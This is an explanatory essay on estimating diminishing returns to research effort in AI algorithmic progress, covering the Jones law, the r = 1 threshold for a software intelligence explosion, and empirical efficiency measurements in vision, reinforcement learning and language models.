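# Estimating diminishing returns to research effort in AI algorithmic progress

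## What the returns parameter is and why the value one matters

AI systems get better partly because developers train and run them on more computing power, and partly because researchers find algorithms that do more with the same computing power. The second kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress, and it takes research. The returns to research effort, written r, is the number of times the algorithms' efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Economists use r to measure how much improvement comes from more research, a question they asked about crops, medicines and computer chips before anyone asked it about AI. Forecasters of AI care about r because it affects what may happen once AI systems do AI research themselves. In the simplest model of that situation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

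The calculation needs a measure of output and a measure of input. The output is algorithmic efficiency, A, which describes how little compute or data an algorithm needs to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to a base year. If a new image classifier matches an old one with a quarter of the compute, A has risen from 1 to 4. "Algorithmic" is a little loose here, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better training data may account for most of the gain. Research input, I, is a measure of research effort, such as the number of authors, papers or laboratory staff, or a mix of staff and compute.

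### The Jones law of motion

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, supplied the equation that connects the two, and economists now call it the Jones law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Growth rates here are continuous annual rates in natural logarithms, so a quantity that doubles every year has a growth rate of about 0.69, and one that doubles every two years has a rate of about 0.35. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace and does not affect r.

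The exponent λ (lambda) describes how strongly the pace of progress responds to research input, I, at a given moment. Doubling I multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5, perhaps because some of them unknowingly do the same work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) describes how fast progress gets harder as efficiency, A, rises. If research input stays the same, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(−β). When β is 0, improvements don't get harder and the growth rate stays constant. When β is 1, each doubling halves the growth rate, and when β is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter.

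The two effects are easy to confuse because both make extra research less productive. If λ is below 1, one thousand people working for ten years get further than ten thousand people working for one year, because fewer people duplicate each other's work at any moment. β doesn't affect which group gets further, since both face the same sequence of increasingly hard problems.

Some papers write the law for the absolute rate of progress instead of the growth rate. The growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A, so multiplying both sides of the equation by A gives

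dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × I^λ

This is the same law with the same λ and β. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use this form in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Readers comparing papers have to check which form is in use, because a β of 0.5 appears as an exponent of −0.5 in one form and +0.5 in the other.

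### From whole economies to AI software

Jones wrote the law to fix a problem in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. In Romer's model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, and a country that doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate. Economists call this prediction a scale effect, and Jones argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts it. Setting β above 0 removes the scale effect. Constant growth then requires a research force that keeps growing. In the long run a research force can grow only about as fast as the population, so long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth.

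The best-known evidence that β is above 0 comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it, which they calculated as research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. For Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the growth rate held steady at about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose by a factor of 18. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. They also found declines in most of their series on crop yields and medical research, in more than 85% of their sample of firms, and in the US economy as a whole, where research productivity halved about every 13 years. The version published in the *American Economic Review*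 (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) still concludes that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve everywhere they looked.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* rejects that wording in its title. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about the data but a dispute about what they mean. Clancy's example is American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre per year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. The growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, which Bloom and colleagues would count as ideas getting harder to find. Critics reply that the same effort kept producing the same number of extra bushels. In the Jones law, both sides are describing a β of 1, where constant effort yields constant absolute gains and shrinking proportional ones.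 Clancy also points out that research productivity could fall because research institutions changed rather than because easy discoveries ran out. An estimate of β does not distinguish between these explanations, which matters if AI systems later do the research in differently organised institutions.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied the law to software. They fitted it to a chess engine, computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver, and made a new fit to US productivity data. Ho and Whitfill object that Jones built the law for economies where researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while forecasters now apply the same equation to a situation where research input might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

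### Reading r as doublings

The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of I when both grow at constant rates. Under that condition, the left side of the Jones law is constant, so the right side must be too. The rise in I^λ must exactly cancel the fall in A^(−β), which happens when λ times the growth rate of I equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I is then λ/β. For example, if research input grows at 0.3 a year and r is 2, efficiency grows at 0.6 a year.

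Each doubling of research along such a path multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is 0.5, doubling research multiplies efficiency by 1.41, and doubling efficiency takes four times the research. If r is 1, doubling research doubles efficiency. If r is 2, doubling research quadruples efficiency.

Some authors count doublings of the research done each year, others doublings of all the research done so far. The research group Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses cumulative research. On a steady path the choice makes no difference, because a quantity that grows exponentially and its running total double at the same pace. Off that path, the exact solution of the law, which Erdil and colleagues derive, is more informative:

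A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β × θ × (the sum of I^λ over the time from t₁ to t₂)

If λ is 1, the sum is the total research done in the period. Once A has risen far above its starting value, it is proportional to total research raised to the power r, which here equals 1/β. If λ is below 1, the same total research achieves more when it is spread over a longer time, so cumulative effort alone does not determine A.

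### Diminishing returns on both sides of one

Research can have diminishing returns even when r is above 1, though people often assume otherwise. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, and r can still take any positive value. For Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2 with λ set to 1, which makes r equal to 5. Over the 43 years of their data, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. Yet each doubling of density took more researchers than the last, and by the end it took 18 times as many as at the start. The corresponding β for the US economy as a whole was 3.4, which makes r about 0.3. Research productivity still fell faster in semiconductors, because the industry expanded its research so quickly and used up the easier ideas sooner.

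The terminology makes this mistake easy to make. Ho and Whitfill, for instance, call the case of r above 1 "increasing returns", which is right in absolute terms if λ is 1. In that case, r exceeds 1 exactly when β is below 1, which makes the exponent 1 − β in the second form of the law positive. A year of one researcher's work then adds a larger absolute amount to A as A rises, but a smaller percentage. In the literature on r, "diminishing returns" nearly always refers to the percentage.

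### Why the threshold is at one

Absolute gains become important when the output of research feeds back into its input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest version. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for the amount of human-equivalent research that a given quantity of computing power can produce. With a fixed stock of computing power c, research input is I = c × A. Doubling efficiency now doubles the research force as well. Putting this into the second form of the law gives

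dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Everything turns on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls, although efficiency never stops rising.

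Acceleration in this equation is hyperbolic, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. If g is the initial growth rate, this happens after 1/((λ − β) × g) years. With λ at 1, β at 0.5 and efficiency initially growing at 0.69 a year, it takes 2.9 years. With λ at 0.5, β at 0.25 and the same initial growth rate, r is still 2 but it takes 5.8 years. The ratio r therefore determines whether progress accelerates, while the speed of the acceleration depends on λ and β separately. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, and physical limits would end the process at some point. A self-sustaining acceleration of this sort, driven by better software on a fixed stock of hardware, is called a software intelligence explosion.

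Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the requirement then keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Papers per doubling grow by a factor of 3 in the slowing case, which corresponds to an r of 0.63, and by a factor of 1.5 in the accelerating case, an r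 of 1.71. The boundary, r = 1, is a factor of exactly 2, where the extra researchers offset the extra difficulty.

The following values assume, as the toy model does, that λ is 1.

| r | Gain in efficiency from doubling research | Research needed for the next doubling of efficiency, relative to the last | Time the next doubling takes if AI does all the research, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
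| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | the same |
| 2 | 4 times | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |

Progress can still be very fast for a while when r is below 1. Forethought works through a case with r at 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before the slowdown becomes pronounced.

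The threshold of 1 is also specific to this feedback loop. Erdil and colleagues give an example from ordinary growth theory, where an economy reinvests part of its output as capital and the capital supports research. Growth becomes hyperbolic when r plus α exceeds 1, where α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α were one third, an r just over two thirds would be enough. A growing stock of computing power likewise makes acceleration easier than the fixed-compute model implies. However, the model assumes that research depends only on thinking, while actual AI research also needs computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got divergent results from two specifications of how far computing power and thinking can replace each other.

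A must also measure the efficiency of running a system, because the loop closes only if higher efficiency lets the same hardware run more AI researchers. Epoch AI notes that the data on computer vision concern the compute needed for training, and the data on reinforcement learning concern the amount of experience a system needs in order to learn. An r above 1 from such data suggests that the threshold is met, but it estimates a somewhat different quantity.

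### Stating an uncertain r

Researchers rarely have enough data to fix r at a single value, so several of the estimates for AI are probability distributions. A prior is the distribution an analyst gives a parameter before taking the data into account, and a posterior is the prior updated on the data. A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, often 90%. If a posterior for r puts 5% of its probability below 0.6 and 5% above 3, its 90% credible interval runs from 0.6 to 3. Even with a median of 1.5, this posterior would leave a substantial chance that r is below 1.

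## Measuring algorithmic progress in vision, reinforcement learning and language

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from the performance of AI systems because they can't observe it directly. Erdil and colleagues warn that the inferred history of efficiency (A) can change with the model used to infer it. Such changes can affect estimates of r, which on a steady path is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For a given growth rate of research input, doubling the estimated growth rate of efficiency doubles the estimate of r.

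Researchers mostly measure algorithmic progress in two ways. In the first, they fix a score on a benchmark, a standard test of performance, and track how much compute or data successive algorithms need to reach it. In the second, they collect results from many systems, fit a formula that predicts performance from compute, data and date, and calculate how much extra compute would give the same improvement as a year of newer algorithms. Both methods usually produce an estimate of the doubling time, the period over which efficiency doubles. The growth rate is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the doubling time in years. A doubling time of nine months, or 0.75 years, gives a growth rate of 0.92 a year, so the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 2.5 each year.

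### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much computation it took to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and its top five guesses include the correct label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, retrained AlexNet and a series of later networks from open-source code, with little tuning. They calculated the training computation for each network by multiplying the operations per image, the images per pass through the data, and the number of passes needed to match AlexNet.

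EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data and each pass took half as many operations. This gain over seven years corresponds to a doubling time of about 16 months, or a growth rate of 0.52 a year. Moore's law made the same training run about 11 times cheaper over the period.

This method is easy to follow, but small choices affect the result. Hernandez and Brown used a smoother schedule for shrinking the adjustments made to the network during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. AlexNet took 62 passes through the training data to reach 78.8% accuracy and another 28 to gain the last 0.3 points. If its developers had stopped at 62, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold.

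The choice of score can matter much more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how quickly the compute requirement halves at different levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only the network's first guess. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 months at 80%, 5.4 months at 84% and less than a month at 88%. Early networks can reach an easy score with moderately more compute, so newer algorithms save little. But early networks might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard score, which makes newer algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress. Hernandez and Brown checked only one other score, a higher one, and found a doubling time of 17 months, close to their first result.

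Measuring progress against a fixed score also leaves out the advances that first made the score possible. Nobody knows how much compute the best system of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, so the measure excludes AlexNet's own contribution. Hernandez and Brown thought this omission made their figure an underestimate, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more in total efficiency. They also found faster progress in machine translation, where compute requirements fell 61-fold in three years, meaning efficiency doubled every six months.

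### Fitting a formula to many vision models

Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate uses the other method. They collected 124 image classifiers that researchers had tested on ImageNet, with the accuracy, training compute, number of training images and date of each. In their formula, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves. One rises with effective compute and the other with effective data, where "effective" means adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. The formula for effective compute is

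effective compute (in logarithms) = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

Each year adds 0.159, and each doubling of compute adds 0.154 × 0.693, or 0.107. Algorithmic progress therefore takes 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or eight months, to match a doubling of compute. To see how far the result depended on particular data points, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of their data. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, usually rounded to nine, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months, equivalent to growth rates between 0.33 and 2.3 a year. The improvement in the use of data was too small to distinguish from zero.

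Erdil and Besiroglu's doubling time is about half of Hernandez and Brown's. They attribute the difference partly to AlexNet's low score and partly to the retraining of old networks with modern software libraries, which include improvements that the original developers didn't have. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded such re-implementations from their own data.

The interval is wide because 124 models are few for a formula with seven parameters. Several very different sets of parameter values fit the data about equally well, and in 2% to 5% of resamples the fit switches from one set to another. Erdil and Besiroglu had to use prior distributions to keep the parameters for data within reasonable bounds.

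### Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game. Experience is harder to collect on a physical robot than in a simulator, so Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, measured how much experience algorithms need rather than how much compute. Dorner defined sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of environment steps an algorithm takes to reach a given score.

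The main data concern 57 Atari games. Dorner read the number of game frames off the learning curves in published papers rather than retraining the algorithms. The fixed score was the median performance, relative to humans, of DQN, a 2015 system trained on 200 million frames per game. For the date of each later publication, Dorner recorded the fewest frames any algorithm had needed by then to match DQN, and then fitted an exponential curve to these records. Sample efficiency doubled every 11 months, a growth rate of 0.76 a year. With three somewhat later systems as baselines, the doubling times were 10, 15 and 18 months.

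Dorner also looked at simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The average doubling time was 11 months for algorithms given the exact state of the simulation and five months for those given only an image. The five-month figure covers a short period, since researchers introduced the benchmark in 2018. If the trend for one walking task continued, an algorithm would learn the task from a single step of experience within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

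Improving sample efficiency can take more compute, because algorithms can learn more from each frame by going over it repeatedly. Researchers improved the sample efficiency of one existing Atari system more than tenfold just by changing its settings to do this, and one such version used 32 times as much compute per frame. Dorner also notes that most published systems aimed for a high final score rather than for learning from few frames. If researchers paid more attention to sample efficiency over time, some of the measured progress reflects a change of goal.

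### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the formula method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was how well a model predicts the next piece of text in three standard collections, two from Wikipedia and one mostly of news articles. They started from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as the model and its training data grow:

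loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E, a, b, p and q are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the date, so that a 2023 model with a billion parameters behaves like a larger model from 2013. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective N and effective D. If each doubled every 16.8 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

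"Algorithmic progress in language models" compares about 90 versions of its formula by how well each predicts models left out of the fit. The preferred version gives a doubling time for algorithmic efficiency of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), equivalent to a growth rate of 0.99 a year (0.58 to 1.85). Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The first interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that the preferred formula is correct. Epoch AI also reports a later interval, calculated from updated data, in which efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

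Language models got better algorithms and more compute at the same time, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Ho and colleagues calculated that, if their trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms improved efficiency about 22,000-fold while the physical compute of training runs rose about a million-fold. They caution that no comparison between models in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. The estimate also covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later stages that teach it to follow instructions or reason at length.

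The published estimates of r for vision, reinforcement learning and language use these growth rates (0.92, 0.76 and 0.99 a year) or the data behind them. The rates are historical, and the most recent language model in the data dates from 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

### Newer measurements

Long trends are hard to measure with language benchmarks because models soon reach the top score, after which the benchmark can't distinguish between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. The paper assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two, with a score of 50% when they are equal. Models evaluated on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so the scale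 can compare models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark.

The second step was to separate algorithms from compute with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k without mixing in algorithmic progress, they compared models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, since all the models in a family share the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. That is worth 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 units of ln(compute), so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year. The doubling time is 4.7 months.

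The estimate's main weakness is its dependence on k, which measures how much compute contributes to capability. When k is lower, more of the observed improvement is attributed to algorithms. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. With the statistical uncertainty within each family included, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year. The result also depends on which models count as the frontier. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms, as measured by b, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9 times a year.

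Other recent estimates of training efficiency growth range from below to above six times a year. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a median estimate of 16 times a year from Scher and an estimate of three times a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Some of these estimates use the fixed-score method, which can be badly wrong when few models are available. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give an efficiency gain of 5^12, or 244 million, times a year. The essay's author, who also worked on the 2024 language study, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses that efficiency improves about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

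Replacing the older figure for language (three times a year) with the essay's guess (ten times a year) raises the continuous growth rate from 1.10 to 2.30 per year. If nothing else changed, this would slightly more than double r.

All these estimates concern training. For the cost of running a model, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies on *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which infers efficiency from the prices of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell because hardware got cheaper and algorithms got better. After removing the hardware part, about 1.3-fold a year, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 3.22-fold yearly improvement to algorithms (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), equivalent to a continuous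 growth rate of 1.17 a year. The estimate comes from a small set of models over less than two years.

| Source | What the researchers measured | Period | Doubling time | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute for AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 0.52 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for image classification | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 0.92 |
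| Dorner | Game frames needed to match DQN on Atari | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 0.76 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for text prediction | 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 0.99 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a general capability score | up to 2025 | 4.7 months | 1.77 |
| *The Price of Progress*, as Tadepalli reports it | Cost of running a model at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, net of hardware | 2024–2025 | 7.1 months | 1.17 |

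### Training, running and learning from experience

Some of the disagreement between estimates is only apparent, because they measure different kinds of efficiency: in training a system, in running it (inference) or in learning from experience. The feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion depends most directly on inference efficiency.

Analysts have often used training figures anyway, because much more data exists on training. Some evidence supports this. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run an image classifier at AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, so efficiency doubled every 15 months, compared with every 16 months for training. Tadepalli likewise points out that the growth rate of 1.17 estimated from inference prices is close to the 0.99 for pre-training.

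But developers can also trade training efficiency for inference efficiency. Training a small model for longer than usual, or teaching it to imitate a larger one (distillation), makes it cheaper to run for its level of performance. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute allows a tenfold saving in inference. Falling prices can therefore reflect more training compute as well as better algorithms. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, compared with the factor of 3.22 per year that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to algorithms.

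Tadepalli responded to the disagreement by averaging four growth rates, giving half the weight to the inference figure of 1.17 and a sixth each to 0.99 for language, 0.92 for vision and a much lower estimate of 0.09. The weighted average is 0.92 a year, with a 95% range from 0.42 to 2.02. The low estimate comes from experiments that cast doubt on an assumption behind most of the others.

### Gains that depend on scale

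The formulas for vision and language treat a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier, so one that saves half the compute in a small training run also saves half in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without particular innovations.

Gundlach and colleagues first took a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and removed modern components one at a time. Most components saved less than a factor of two in compute. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM architecture to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times, but the savings overlapped. Even after adding other innovations from the literature, the researchers could account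 for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, and the efficiency gap between the two widened. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating the trend to the compute developers used in 2017 gives an efficiency gain of about 77-fold. By contrast, removing the later components from the Transformer reduced its efficiency by about the same factor at every scale.

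Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gave a total gain over the LSTM of a factor of 3,360. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from replacing the "Kaplan" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data with the "Chinchilla" rule, a change that also matters more at larger scales. Everything else counted contributes a factor of only about 2.6.

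This can produce a steady trend without any new ideas. Suppose a new architecture trained with C units of compute performs as well as an old one trained with C^(4/3) units. The new architecture is then C^(1/3) times as efficient, a gain of 10 when C is a thousand and 100 when C is a million. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the gain over the old architecture grows 1.6-fold a year, doubling about every 18 months, even if nobody has discovered anything since the new architecture appeared and progress measured against it is therefore zero.

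The same experiments can therefore support very different growth rates. A 3,360-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 is a growth rate of 0.74 a year, not far below the 0.99 in the 2024 study. Tadepalli's figure of 0.09 a year includes only the factor of 2.6 that doesn't depend on scale. (Tadepalli quotes a larger total gain, 6,930, but the part that doesn't depend on scale is the same.) The lower figure is closer to what research achieved at a fixed scale, but it leaves out the Transformer's contribution entirely, which is too strict because the Transformer was more efficient than the LSTM even in the small experiments.

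Scale dependence complicates estimates of r. Dividing efficiency growth by growth in research input attributes the whole gain to research, including any part that came from using existing ideas with a larger training budget. That part would stop if training budgets stopped growing. *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that estimates of r may be too high for this reason, although replacing old efficiency figures with newer ones raises the estimates.

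The evidence for scale dependence is limited. The largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers around five orders of magnitude in compute, so a small error in the slopes would become large. The experiments also provide little evidence about training data or the later stages of training, where much of the recent effort has gone.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

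When a new model needs less training text than an old one to reach the same performance, either its algorithm learns more from the same amount of text or the text is better. Ho and colleagues (2024) state that their method can't separate these two causes. Their fitted formula attributed more of the improvement to efficient use of data than to efficient use of parameters. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for instance, data efficiency accounted for 16.8% of the improvement and parameter efficiency for 2.1%, with larger models and datasets responsible for the rest. Epoch AI cautions that small changes in the fitting procedure sometimes reverse which of the two contributes more, while the estimated overall rate of progress is more stable.

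Data probably matters a lot. Developers used to train on text straight from the web. They now filter it heavily, pay specialist companies for examples and have AI systems write new material aimed at particular skills. Distillation shows how large the effect on measured efficiency can be. DistilBERT, an early example, retained 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. Most datasets record only that 3%, although DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT. The 2025 benchmark study excluded models known to be distilled and still found a factor of six, so distillation alone does not explain the fast estimates.

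The estimate of r depends on whether savings come from algorithms or from datasets, though the distinction may not matter for the feedback loop if AI systems can produce both. If better data caused much of the growth in A, the research input should include the money and labour that went into the data, and a count of researchers leaves most of that out.

### Differences between developers and over time

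The 2024 language study assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date, although some are well ahead of others. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Comparing models within a family, as the 2025 study does, avoids part of the problem, but then a handful of Llama models determines the estimate.

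None of the studies fully covers post-training, the stages after pre-training in which developers teach a model to reason or to use tools. Epoch AI's list includes an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics benchmarks. Developers publish too little about the compute they use for post-training for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

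Most of these studies also produce one average rate for the whole period. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models in the early years to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that progress was constant. In the 2024 language study, Ho and colleagues split the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a clear speed-up only for the 2017 split. The Atari records are more uneven. Sample efficiency hardly improved in 2016, and when Dorner wrote, the best result for the full set of games dated from 2018.

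Progress may also have accelerated after the period covered by most of the data. In the 2025 study, the capabilities of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. These rates include the effect of growing compute. The test used to locate the change also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If the change is real, a rate averaged over the previous decade is too low for current models.

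An average rate of efficiency improvement is enough to calculate the growth-rate ratio, which gives a quick estimate of r. Estimating λ and β separately requires data on how efficiency responded as research effort rose and fell. Such data exist for the chess engine Stockfish but not for the systems forecasters care about most.

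## Measuring research effort

Calculating the growth-rate ratio requires growth rates for both efficiency and research input, I. Researchers can't observe research input directly either, so they count something that should rise and fall with it.

The count of research effort can be incomplete. If it always captures a tenth of the real effort, the constant θ in the Jones law absorbs the missing factor of ten and the estimate of r stays the same. But an error in the count's growth rate changes the estimate. If real effort grows at 0.4 a year and the count grows at 0.8, the estimate of r is half what it should be.

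### Authors, papers, staff and spending

For every software field except chess, Erdil and colleagues measure research input as the number of different people who published papers on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications. They count someone who works on the subject full time the same as a student who helped with a single paper.

Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more and should carry more weight. (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure as a count of unique authors, but Ho and Whitfill's essay refers to papers.) If researchers start publishing more papers each, the number of papers grows faster than the number of authors, which lowers the estimate of r even if nobody does more useful work.

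Neither count includes researchers who don't publish their work, such as many who train models at AI companies. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, which combines OpenAI's staff numbers with its spending on compute.

Economists often start from spending, as Bloom and colleagues did when they divided it by wages. For the whole US economy, they used national investment in intellectual property and the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Dividing by earnings removes the effect of rising pay. In growth rates,

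growth of effort = growth of spending − growth of pay

If a laboratory's wage bill grew at 0.9 a year and pay per researcher at 0.3, effort would have grown at 0.6. This estimate depends on an accurate pay figure. When a field expands quickly, employers compete for the same few specialists and bid up their salaries. Dividing the wage bill by the average earnings of all graduates would then count part of the specialists' pay rise as extra research.

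*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same calculation for AI companies, but the data for it don't exist yet. Companies publish too little about their research spending over time. There is also no ready-made price index for AI research. Such an index would have to combine researchers' pay, which doesn't fall, with the price of computing power, which falls quickly.

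For some technologies, no measure of research effort seems good enough. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the price of artificial light, which economists have tracked over a long period. They gave up because they didn't know how to add up the research that had lowered the price, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Research effort is easier to measure for the chess engine Stockfish. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, so Erdil and colleagues could use the number of tests completed each day.

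### Defining a field with OpenAlex tags

OpenAlex tags papers with concepts, each of which has a code. To find authors in computer vision, Erdil and colleagues kept only papers tagged both "computer vision" (C31972630) and "deep learning" (C108583219). Ho and Whitfill did the same for language models with "natural language processing" (C204321447) and "deep learning". For reinforcement learning, both teams used a single tag (C97541855).

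The table below gives the growth of Erdil and colleagues' author counts, worked out by dividing each field's efficiency growth by its growth-rate ratio.

| Field | Tags required | Period | Growth in authors per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Computer vision and deep learning | 2012–2022 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 0.46 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability | Boolean satisfiability problem | 1997–2018 | 0.08 |
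| Solvers for linear programming | Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 0.07 |

A rate of 0.64 means that the number of vision authors almost doubled every year and rose roughly 600-fold in a decade. Much of that rise may come from established vision researchers taking up deep learning, which was still a minority interest in computer vision when AlexNet appeared in 2012. The count treats them as new researchers. Without the "deep learning" tag, the count would probably have grown more slowly and r would have been higher. But the tag fits the output measure, because the image classifiers in the efficiency data are mostly deep networks.

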